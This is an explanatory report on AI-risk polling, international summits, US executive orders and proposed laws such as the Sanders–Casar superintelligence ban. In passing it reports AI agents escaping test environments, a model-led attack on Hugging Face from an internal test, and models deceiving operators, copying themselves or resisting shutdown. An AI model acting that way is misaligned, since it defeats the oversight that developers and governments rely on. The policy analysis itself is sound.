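Zhang and Dafoe tested the effect of wording in their 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans. They borrowed a statement from a 2017 EU poll, that robots and AI "are technologies that require careful management". Some respondents saw it with "AI", some with "robots" and some with both (GovAI's *General attitudes toward AI*). The average answers differed by less than a tenth of a point, which could easily be chance (GovAI's *Appendix C*). However, this statement was unlikely to show much difference, because most people would probably agree with any version of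 it. In Austria, for example, 86% had agreed with the original.

The choice of danger seems to matter more. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach et al., 2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while risks to jobs and to children had the most potential to mobilise people. The study looked for messages that get people to act, so it doesn't show which risk people consider most important. But it suggests that a question about "serious harm", which brings jobs and children to mind, would attract more support than one about extinction.

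The number of answers people can give also affects poll results. When a 2023 American poll asked for the single most likely cause of extinction, 8% chose a pandemic and 4% chose AI. When YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) let Americans choose up to three causes, 26% included a pandemic. Some of that rise may be a real change, but people are much more likely to include less obvious threats when they have a second and third choice.

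Published experiments on the agree/disagree format in AI polls are hard to find, but survey researchers have long known that some people agree with almost any statement. Suppose 10% of respondents do this and the rest favour making AI risk a priority by 60 to 40. Then 64% will agree that it should be a priority, but if the pollster reverses the statement, 46% will agree that it should not be. This tendency may have somewhat inflated the "global priority" results in the US and Australia.

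Mentioning a drawback should reduce support only if people see it as one. In an April 2026 survey of 2,000 people in the UK by King's College London, two-thirds thought AI companies should be closely regulated even if that slows development (ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI*). That is about the same as the 69% who told Opinium they wanted more regulation, in response to a question that mentioned no drawback. As with Quinnipiac's American question on safety standards, many people may not mind slower AI. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes a drawback that many people do mind, in a question about whether their country should work with others on global problems "even if this reduces" its national sovereignty.

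### Who pays for the poll

Advocacy groups commission many polls on AI, and they can get results that help their case without falsifying anything. In 2024 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, surveyed more than 2,000 UK adults with Public First. The press release, ITIF's *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI* (2024), led with hopes that AI would improve people's lives and the economy. It also reported that 66% thought AI was likely to increase unemployment, which a union could have made the headline. Two years later, Public First found for Politico that half of Britons wanted a pause. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which wants stronger rules, found that 89% supported an independent regulator with enforcement powers, according to TechRound.

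A sponsor can also choose which accurate summary of the answers to quote. In earlier American research by Rethink Priorities, the most common estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 was about 1%, but the median was around 15%. A company that opposes regulation could quote the 1% figure, and a campaign for a pause could quote the 15%.

Survey results are sometimes reported in different words from the question people answered. SARA's researchers want the Australian government to do more about AI. Their *80% of Australians think AI risk is a global priority* (Noetel, Saeri and Graham, 2024) describes the 80% as support for preventing "catastrophic risks", although the statement was about extinction. They had no obvious reason to mislead anyone, and "catastrophic" is arguably the less dramatic word. But a reader would take the figure as support for acting on a much wider set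 of dangers.

Telling respondents who funded a poll might also change their answers. Nearly three-quarters of Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies, so a poll that opened by naming OpenAI as its funder would probably get more hostile answers than one that opened by naming a university. This is a guess, because experiments on the question are as scarce as those on agree/disagree questions.

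### One question, rewritten twice

The "global priority" statement is a good one to rewrite, because it has produced such large majorities. It asks people to agree or disagree that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other large risks. Two alternatives would be:

1. "Do you agree or disagree that preventing serious harm from AI should be a global priority?"
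2. "Which should the government spend more on: preventing human extinction from AI, or health care?"

The first would probably raise support, because it keeps the format that makes it easy to agree and covers fraud and lost jobs as well as extinction. The rise might be small in Australia, where 80% already agreed, and larger in the US.

The second version would probably lower support a great deal, perhaps to well under half, because people can't agree with both options and the alternative is something they use and worry about. Rethink Priorities found that some Americans rejected even the original statement, which doesn't ask people to choose, because they thought other priorities mattered more. If the second version instead asked about rules that slow AI companies down, the British and American results suggest that support would hardly fall.

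These predictions are much more likely to be right about the direction of each change than about its size. A pollster could measure the size by giving the original wording and the two alternatives to random thirds of one sample.

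## Governments and international summits

In November 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, the US, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a statement warning that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". Three years later, President Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the US opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

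### From Bletchley to New Delhi

| Summit | Main subject | What governments agreed about severe risks | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Safety of frontier AI | A shared warning about catastrophic harm and problems of control | No leading AI power |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | A plan to work out thresholds for severe risk | China didn't sign the ministers' statement |
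| Paris, February 2025 | Investment, access and sustainability | General support for safe and trustworthy AI | The US and the UK |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Access, adoption and development | Secure and trusted AI, as one of seven themes | No leading AI power |

The Bletchley Declaration warns about both misuse and "unintended issues of control", but it doesn't mention extinction and isn't binding. Getting the United States and China to sign the same warning was still an achievement. The Bletchley summit also started the scientific review that became the *International AI Safety Report*.

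Governments came closest to a real commitment at the Seoul summit. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU described the danger of AI that evades human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself. They planned to define, by the next summit, the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe. Sixteen companies promised to set such thresholds and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them. The wording is strong, but each company chooses its own thresholds and no government can enforce them.

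The Paris declaration contained no thresholds. The French hosts had renamed the event the AI Action Summit, and President Macron used it to announce €109 billion of investment. US Vice President JD Vance told delegates that the AI future would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety", and the US refused to sign the declaration. Britain also refused, but its government complained that the declaration did too little about national security, so its refusal doesn't show that it dismissed AI risk.

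At the New Delhi summit, the hosts' priority was for poorer countries to share in the benefits of AI. The US and China both signed the declaration, which was easy because it required little of them. Developers made new voluntary promises to share data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages. Better testing in languages such as Hindi or Swahili is useful because safeguards may work only in English, but it is a much smaller commitment than the promise in Seoul not to build a model that is too dangerous.

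Catastrophic risk was the main topic at the Bletchley summit, one of several in Seoul, and no longer a main topic in Paris. Hosts choose the agenda, and a country with few frontier developers has more to gain from access to models than from rules on training them. The US administration also changed between the Seoul and Paris summits. The shift in agenda is not evidence that officials had learned the risk was smaller.

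### The safety institutes and their new names

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the time of the Bletchley summit. Its jobs were to test advanced models, research safety, and share its findings with other governments. It is not a regulator and can't demand access to a model or block a release, so it depends on companies to cooperate. This arrangement suits a government facing the evidence dilemma, because officials can collect their own evidence before they commit to any rules.

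In February 2025, three days after the Paris summit, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, changed the name of the UK's AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse images, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

After dropping the word "safety" from its name, the institute kept studying whether AI systems could escape human control, and later that year it launched a fund for alignment research. The change had looked like a retreat from existential risk, but it most hurt people who wanted the institute to study discrimination. They have a fair complaint about the government's priorities, though Kyle justified the change by citing national security and crime, not extinction.

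The US Commerce Department made a similar change in June 2025, when it renamed its own safety institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Under President Biden, the institute had drafted guidelines on how developers could stop people from misusing their most capable models, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet Biden Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). Biden's administration also relied on voluntary promises, and the same document celebrated a commitment from another company.

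### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed his main order on frontier models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The draft had allowed up to 90 days, but industry representatives argued that this would slow releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

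Hacking is a sensible ability to test first, because it is already dangerous and fairly easy to measure. But the order does little about loss of control. It would not cover a model that was good at deceiving its operators but only average at hacking. The review also comes just before release, so a company could use a model internally for months before officials saw it. The attack on Hugging Face, a month after Trump signed the order, came from an internal test.

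The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing. Agencies therefore cannot use that section to require licences, but Congress could still pass a licensing law.

### Trump's response to the September warnings

When company staff and executives called for a slowdown in September, Trump said he had no concerns about extinction, according to Constantin's *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (2026). The EU called for limits the same week. WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reported that Trump then blamed "negative forces" for spreading exaggerated warnings and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". Vance was suspicious of companies that begged for regulation and called it "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to The New Republic's *Trump and JD Vance Completely Shut Down Calls for AI Guardrails*.

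Trump gave no technical reason for thinking the warnings were exaggerated. He was slightly more cautious by November, when he told the leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management.

### The White House accord of 29 September

Two weeks after rejecting guardrails, Trump signed a voluntary accord with the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four commitments. Each company will:

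1. monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure they don't hack other systems "in unintended ways";
2. give an internal team the power to check that these controls work;
3. have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess them too;
4. appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

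This goes further than the June order in one respect, because it covers training as well as release. A company that properly kept the first commitment would have been watching for the kind of behaviour that led to the Hugging Face attack.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord has no common auditor and no single testing method. Two companies could hire auditors with very different standards, and both could report that their controls work. None of the four commitments sets a level of risk at which a company must stop. On that point the accord is weaker than the Seoul promises, which five of the six companies had already made in 2024.

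The tech firms' accord to police their own AI development has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", according to WSVN's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned putting so much faith in self-policing after the summer's hacking incidents. The signatories accepted that it might later make sense to turn the accord's steps into law.

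On the day of the accord, Trump also ordered the government to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows. This is confusing because safety researchers use "superintelligence" for systems that don't yet exist. Trump's officials use it for AI in general, and celebrated "super intelligence" at the launch of a chatbot that helps people use government services. Someone who hears that the US won't "stifle" superintelligence could easily think the government has taken a position on the future systems those researchers worry about.

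### Task forces in the autumn

In October Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a Super Intelligence Force. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the force will consult AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others, and its recommendations are due by 1 February 2027.

Clayton has sounded much more like a regulator than Trump has. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), he said the task force is considering making companies report incidents. He gave the example of Anthropic agents that submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests. He also rejected the idea that a company can blame an autonomous system: "If your product does that, you are responsible." Joanna Bryson made a similar point to British parliamentarians in 2017.

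The Justice Department's task force, announced on 5 November, is mainly about misuse of AI. Its targets include foreign states, criminal organisations and companies that break the law with AI, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). It will also advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". Prosecutors can deter people from using AI to commit crimes, but they can do less about an AI system that does something nobody asked it to do.

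### Talks between Washington and Beijing

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House expected to meet by November. On 10 November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to alert each other directly to serious incidents and to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

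An incident channel could let Washington quickly explain what had happened if an American company's AI agents escaped and attacked a Chinese power company, which Beijing might otherwise take for an act of war. But the channel doesn't limit what either country builds. Trump seemed reluctant even about the channel, telling reporters on 29 September, "we're leading. Why would I want to do anything?"

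The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI shouldn't take major military action on its own. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xinhua, China's state news agency, gave a broader account, in which Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control". Neither account covers how each country would check what the other's armed forces do.

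Since 2023 Chinese President Xi Jinping has called both for AI to stay under human control and for every country to have an equal right to develop it. In Shanghai in July 2026 he said AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices". He has also proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies.

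American export controls conflict with that second half. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US government moved to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. China's commerce ministry said it was "strongly dissatisfied" and threatened countermeasures, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

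### The United Nations

Altman and Amodei took their warnings to the UN Security Council in September 2026. The Council can bind every member state, which no AI summit can do. But the US and China can each veto its resolutions, and the US had told the Council a year earlier that it rejected any attempt by international bodies to govern AI centrally.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance, neither of which can impose rules. Their main advantage is that they include the many countries that don't build frontier AI but would still suffer from a catastrophe.

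### The competition objection

The most common argument against slowing down is that a country that does so alone will lose its lead to a less careful rival. House Speaker Mike Johnson made this argument in September, when he said that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". Amodei gives a similar reason for opposing a full pause.

The objection is most persuasive as an argument about safety. Suppose someone thinks that whoever first builds very powerful AI might lose control of it, and that the US would be more careful than China. An American slowdown would make American AI safer, but it would also make China more likely to build it first, so the total risk could rise.

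Some invented numbers show when this happens. They cover only the risk of catastrophe, not the separate worry that the winner might dominate everyone else.

| Policy | Chance the US is first | Risk if the US is first | Risk if China is first | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 5% | 15% | 7% |
| The US alone slows a lot | 40% | 3% | 15% | 10.2% |
| The US alone slows a little | 78% | 4% | 15% | 6.4% |
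| Both slow | 80% | 3% | 9% | 4.2% |

A long American slowdown increases the total risk here, so the objection is right about that policy. A short one reduces the risk slightly, because the US keeps nearly all of its lead. The result also depends heavily on how careful China would be. If the risk from China getting there first were below 7% instead of 15%, even the long slowdown would reduce the total risk.

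One of the three main replies from people who want a slowdown is that the US could use some of its lead to work on safety. Trump says the US is "leading by a lot". If that is true, the US can wait a few months. If the lead is smaller than he says, that is a better reason to hurry than the one he gives. Slowing American AI development might also slow Chinese companies, to the extent that they learn from American models. But nobody knows exactly how large the lead is, and a government that guessed wrong might not be able to regain it.

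Another reply is that both countries could agree to slow down, as the best result in the table requires, and check that the agreement is kept. Training a frontier model takes so many chips and so much electricity that it is hard to hide. Inspectors could visit large data centres, much as American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile sites. They would find it harder to tell whether the chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions, and with better algorithms a country that cheated could do more with fewer chips. Each side would also worry about spies among the inspectors. Verification therefore looks possible for a limit on very large training runs, but much less so for a ban on particular research. Bessent's plan to compare testing methods would help a little, since the two countries can't agree on a dangerous level of capability until they measure it in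 the same way.

The last reply is that neither government wants an AI that nobody controls. Whether this is enough depends on what each side fears. If both mainly fear being dominated by the other, each has a reason to cheat on an agreement, because the cheater would win. Cheating is much less attractive if they mainly fear losing control, since the cheater may be the first victim. Evidence about loss of control could therefore make cooperation easier, even if it came from an embarrassing accident. But it would have to convince both governments, and the attack on Hugging Face did not convince Trump.

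The objection is also much weaker against milder measures. Reporting an incident takes a few days of an employee's time, and an outside audit can go on while training continues. The White House signed an accord that includes some checks, so it must think they are compatible with winning. Its allies are also inconsistent about slowing down. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, told Altman and Amodei to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models scared them. China would gain just as much if two of the leading American companies slowed down voluntarily as it would if the law required them to.

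### How careful China would be

Chinese policy gives some support to the idea that China and other countries share an interest in keeping AI under control. China signed the Bletchley Declaration, and its official AI safety framework lists loss of control among the risks. Since 2023 it has also required companies to pass a security assessment before offering many chatbots to the public, while the American equivalent is voluntary. This makes it hard to assume that China is simply the less careful country. However, the Chinese assessments are largely about political content, so a model that avoids every forbidden subject could still deceive its operators.

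Xi's speeches are weaker evidence. A country that is behind in AI has reason to ask the leading country to cooperate and share, whatever it thinks about extinction. His support for open-source AI also fits badly with a strong fear of losing control of AI, because nobody can recall a dangerous model once people around the world have downloaded it. He may think today's models are too weak for this to matter, or care more about loosening American control of the technology.

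Actions that required some sacrifice from China would be much more convincing, such as holding back a powerful model because it failed a safety test, or letting foreign experts inspect a large data centre. A less demanding early test for both governments is whether either will use the incident channel to report an accident that the other hasn't already discovered.

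## Parliaments, Congress and state legislatures

A company can break the White House accord of September 2026 without breaking the law, and only legislatures can change that. The EU, California and New York have passed laws that require developers of the most capable models to manage severe risks. None of these laws stops anyone from building superintelligence, but by autumn 2026 members of the British Parliament and the US Congress had introduced bills that would do so.

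### Britain's two Houses

In February 2024 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published *Large language models and generative AI*. The committee considered it almost certain that existential risks would not materialise within three years, and highly likely that they wouldn't within ten. It thought a catastrophe that killed thousands of people in Britain was unlikely within three years, but couldn't rule one out. It told ministers not to let existential risk distract them from AI's opportunities and more immediate dangers.

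British intelligence analysts use "highly likely" for chances of roughly 80–90%. On that scale, the committee's judgement would leave at least a one-in-ten chance of existential risks materialising by 2034. The committee probably meant a much lower risk, but it gave no number. It still asked the AI Safety Institute to publish an assessment of the routes to catastrophe and the warning signs.

By December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians had gone much further, signing a statement that called for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems and described superintelligence as a threat to national and global security. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, organised the statement and drafted the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in 2026.

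Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that the bill would ban AI systems that could seriously damage national security because they can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities. The bill would also restrict the steps that lead to such systems, create criminal offences, and oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban. The definition is based on what a system could do to people in authority, so no one would have to compare machine and human intelligence. But a prosecutor would still have to show that a system could subvert the authorities, even if it had not yet done so. Out-Law notes that bills from individual members very rarely become law.

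In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. The Royal Society had advised nearly the opposite in 2017, favouring rules by sector. The committee based its case on human rights, so its call isn't evidence that its members fear extinction. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to create binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but two years later it hadn't introduced a bill to create them.

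### The Senate since 2023

Sam Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. Its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, read him a line Altman had written in 2015, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs, and Altman answered about jobs. After Gary Marcus, another witness, pointed out that Altman had not said what his worst fear was, Altman told the senators that the industry could do "significant harm to the world".

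Senators' bills soon became more specific about severe risks. The Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act, introduced in the Congress that ended in January 2025, would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department.

The Republican Josh Hawley then proposed compulsory testing in 2025. His bill, S. 2938, covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ basic calculations (ETO AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, 2025). The bill's list of incidents includes loss of control and "scheming behavior", according to a summary on Congress Docket, so it would almost certainly have covered the attack on Hugging Face. The Department of Energy would run the tests, and developers that refused to comply would be fined at least $1 million a day (Legisletter's *S. 2938*). A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a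 day, so it could afford the minimum fine if it wanted to avoid a test.

A March 2026 draft bill from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders (2026) would have halted construction of new AI data centres. Its findings quote both the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 statement on superintelligence, so the people drafting legislation were at least aware of them.

### What the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would prohibit

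Sanders announced a more direct bill on 3 September 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. He introduced the Senate version, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day.

*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) explains that the bill counts a system as superintelligent if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

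The first part leaves open which humans the system has to outperform. If the comparison is with average adults, a court might decide that companies are already selling superintelligence, because leading models can do many things that an average adult can't. If the comparison is with the best expert in each field, the ban might not apply until a system is already very hard to control.

An earlier summary of the bill was stricter, covering systems that "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released Astra, a model its president thought might qualify as artificial general intelligence. If the earlier wording had been law, the company might have been breaking it.

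The second part is closer to what people fear, but nobody can safely test whether a system could destroy humanity. The bill therefore also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions (Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026)). Officials can test for these abilities, so this part of the ban may have the most immediate effect. It could also be too broad, because language models can already deceive people, and sometimes do so at a user's request, as when a chatbot bluffs in a game of poker.

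AI companies would have an incentive to train a model until it just passed the government's tests. Legislators met the same problem with the federal assault weapons ban of 1994, which identified many of the guns it covered by features such as bayonet mounts. Manufacturers removed the features and sold similar guns.

### The pause, the department and the penalties

The bill also pauses work on "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. Ten thousand chips that each do 400 trillion useful calculations a second would reach that total in about a month. The threshold is low enough to cover GPT-4, which came out in March 2023 and took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, by Epoch AI's estimate. The head of the new department would adjust the threshold every year, which matters because better methods let developers build the same abilities with less computing power.

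During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that was not already public, according to The Standard. People could keep using existing chatbots. Read literally, the rule would also stop a company from retraining a released model to fix a dangerous flaw, so the sponsors would need to check that it has an exception for safety work.

The pause would end when a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set its rules, so the length of the pause is very hard to predict. In 2002 and 2003 the government opened the Department of Homeland Security in about three months, mostly by merging existing agencies. The AI department would have to recruit scarce specialists, many of them from the companies it would regulate, and the Senate would have to confirm its leaders. A president who wanted to end the pause would have to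 build the department quickly, but senators could prolong the pause by delaying the nominees.

After that, developers would need a charter from the department. They would have to submit plans before starting work on a covered system and get approval before releasing it. The department could order a company to disconnect a system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperable, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Because the department would see the plans first, it could stop a project like the one at OpenAI that led to the Hugging Face attack. Under Trump's June order, officials see a model only just before release, and only if the developer agrees.

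Company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. Others could be barred from working in the AI industry for ten years. A company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as forced dissolution. These are severe penalties for breaking a rule whose central term is vague. A researcher could risk 20 years in prison without knowing whether the "human" in the definition means an average human.

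The department would also supervise "the destruction of artificial superintelligence", according to the sponsors' release (Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*). That could work for a system found early, on a computer its developers still control, but it is hard to see how it would work for one that could already disempower humanity.

### Reasons for and against the ban

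Several employees of leading AI companies back the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go "either extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, thought the current path would most likely end in an existential catastrophe. If he is right, a ban is easy to justify, but most researchers in AI Impacts' surveys put the risk far lower.

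Sanders's office also cites the companies' own statements that they would stop or pause if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards, and complains that none has taken meaningful steps to honour them. That complaint is too sweeping, because OpenAI temporarily paused training in August and September. The statements are still a good argument for a law that forces companies to stop under the conditions they have named, but a weaker one for a permanent ban, because the companies promised to stop only until they could proceed safely.

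The ban is "permanent" in that it has no end date. Landes notes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that a later Congress would have to pass another law to lift it. Signatories of the 2025 statement accepted conditions for lifting a prohibition, but the bill doesn't include them.

Casar denies that the bill is hostile to AI in general and has talked enthusiastically about medical breakthroughs. Many specialised medical programs, such as those that predict protein shapes, take far fewer than 10²⁵ operations to train and could continue. But the pause would delay new general-purpose models that help researchers read papers and design experiments.

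Even some people who worry about superintelligence have reservations about the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Casar acknowledged that people in the technology industry and elsewhere object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement, a form of the competition objection. The bill would require the new department to work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence worldwide, and it supports export controls for the same purpose.

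Sanders compares this to Ronald Reagan's nuclear negotiations with Mikhail Gorbachev. The comparison fits a joint ban, since their 1987 treaty eliminated a whole class of missiles. But the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed their missiles together, whereas the bill would pause American development immediately and leave negotiations for later.

### Independent evaluation, incident reports and shutdown

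Most other members of Congress are considering much more modest measures. In June 2026, Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released a draft of the Great American AI Act (FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*). It would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, a basis in law and up to $100 million a year for three years. The centre would evaluate models and write voluntary standards. Large frontier developers would have to report critical safety incidents to the government.

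The draft would also stop states from regulating the development of frontier models, though they could still regulate models after deployment. California and New York already require developers to plan for catastrophic risks, and the draft would replace at least some of those duties with voluntary standards. It could leave less binding law on catastrophic risk than there is now.

The Stop Rogue AI Act is milder still. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, want the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish guidelines for deploying AI agents safely. Common Dreams reports that these would be voluntary.

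AP reports that other proposals would require companies to be open about high-risk models, or to keep a "kill switch" so they can stop a system after a breach. The switch is a sensible minimum, and few voters would understand why a company didn't have one. But somebody has to notice the problem and decide to use the switch, and OpenAI missed the early signs of the Hugging Face attack. A switch in the developer's data centre also can't stop a copy of the model running on someone else's computers. Independent evaluation complements the switch, because outside testers may discover beforehand whether a model tries to copy itself or resist shutdown.

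### Laws that name severe risks

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, the strictest of the main American bills. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and forbidden them to release one that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, which relies much more on disclosure.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Severe risk it names | What developers must do |
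|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Vetoed | Critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure | Keep a full shutdown ability, hire outside auditors, hold back models that pose an unreasonable risk |
| California SB 53 (2025) | In force | Catastrophic risk, meaning that one incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers |
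| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Takes effect in January 2027 | Catastrophic risk, on similar lines to California | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours |
| EU AI Act (2024) | In force for general-purpose models | Systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm to health, safety, rights or society | Test models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, keep models secure |

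None of these laws makes extinction a separate category. California's threshold of 50 casualties would cover both human extinction and a mass poisoning through a water supply. This makes the law easier to defend to people who don't believe in existential risk, but it also lets a company comply without planning for extinction.

SB 53 counts a model that evades its developer's control as a source of catastrophic risk, but it requires developers to report loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face attack, so any duty to report a similar attack would depend on another provision, about models that deceive their developers. That provision exempts deception in tests designed to bring it out, so the kind of incident that alarmed the industry most could easily go unreported.

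New York's legislature originally voted to forbid the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the law closer to California's. Both laws require developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risk but mostly let them decide how much risk is acceptable.

The EU's law goes further. It uses the same 10²⁵ threshold as Sanders and Casar's pause, but developers who cross it can carry on working, though they must test the model and reduce its risks. The European Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. A voluntary code on how to comply lists loss of control as one of four risks that developers must examine, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Of the laws in force, this one comes closest to imposing a duty to prevent an existential catastrophe,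 but much depends on how strictly the Commission enforces it.

California may become stricter. The Los Angeles Times reports that in September 2026 Governor Newsom ordered officials to speed up a state law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies. Two years earlier, he vetoed SB 1047, which included such oversight.

### How many legislators are worried

It is hard to find published surveys that ask national legislators how likely they think an AI catastrophe is. Signature counts are a poor substitute. The roughly 100 legislators who signed ControlAI's statement make up about one in fifteen members of the two British Houses, or fewer if some sit in the devolved parliaments. In September 2026, ten US House members from both parties asked their leaders to fast-track AI oversight bills after AI agents had escaped from test environments (ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial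 Superintelligence Act*). They make up about 2% of the House.

Like the open letters, both counts miss people who agree but didn't sign. They may also overstate concern about extinction. A legislator who wants oversight because AI agents broke into a company's computers might think talk of human extinction is absurd.

The closest thing to a proper survey is of local officials in the US, whom Sophia Hatz and colleagues questioned in 2022 and 2023. Most supported federal oversight of AI. The harms they expected included more surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation. These officials don't write national law, and they answered before the incidents of 2026. But their answers fit the rest of the evidence, in which many more legislators support regulating AI than are known to believe it might end humanity.

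### Prospects after the November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the ban's original supporters, wants a pause, regulation and the ban at the top of the party's agenda from "day 1". In early December, both versions of the bill were still in committee. They will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

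Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump could veto whatever passes. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers, which would require many Republican votes. Some Republicans have joined Democrats on proposals to slow AI down, but a ban with 20-year prison sentences would go much further than those proposals.

In December, AP found no consensus on which ideas might make it into a final law. Members of Congress hadn't agreed whether federal rules should override state ones, or whether the Senate needs a new AI committee. Nat Purser, whose institute supports compulsory audits of frontier developers, saw "real dealmaking potential" in the next Congress because the public is more engaged and states have been passing their own laws.

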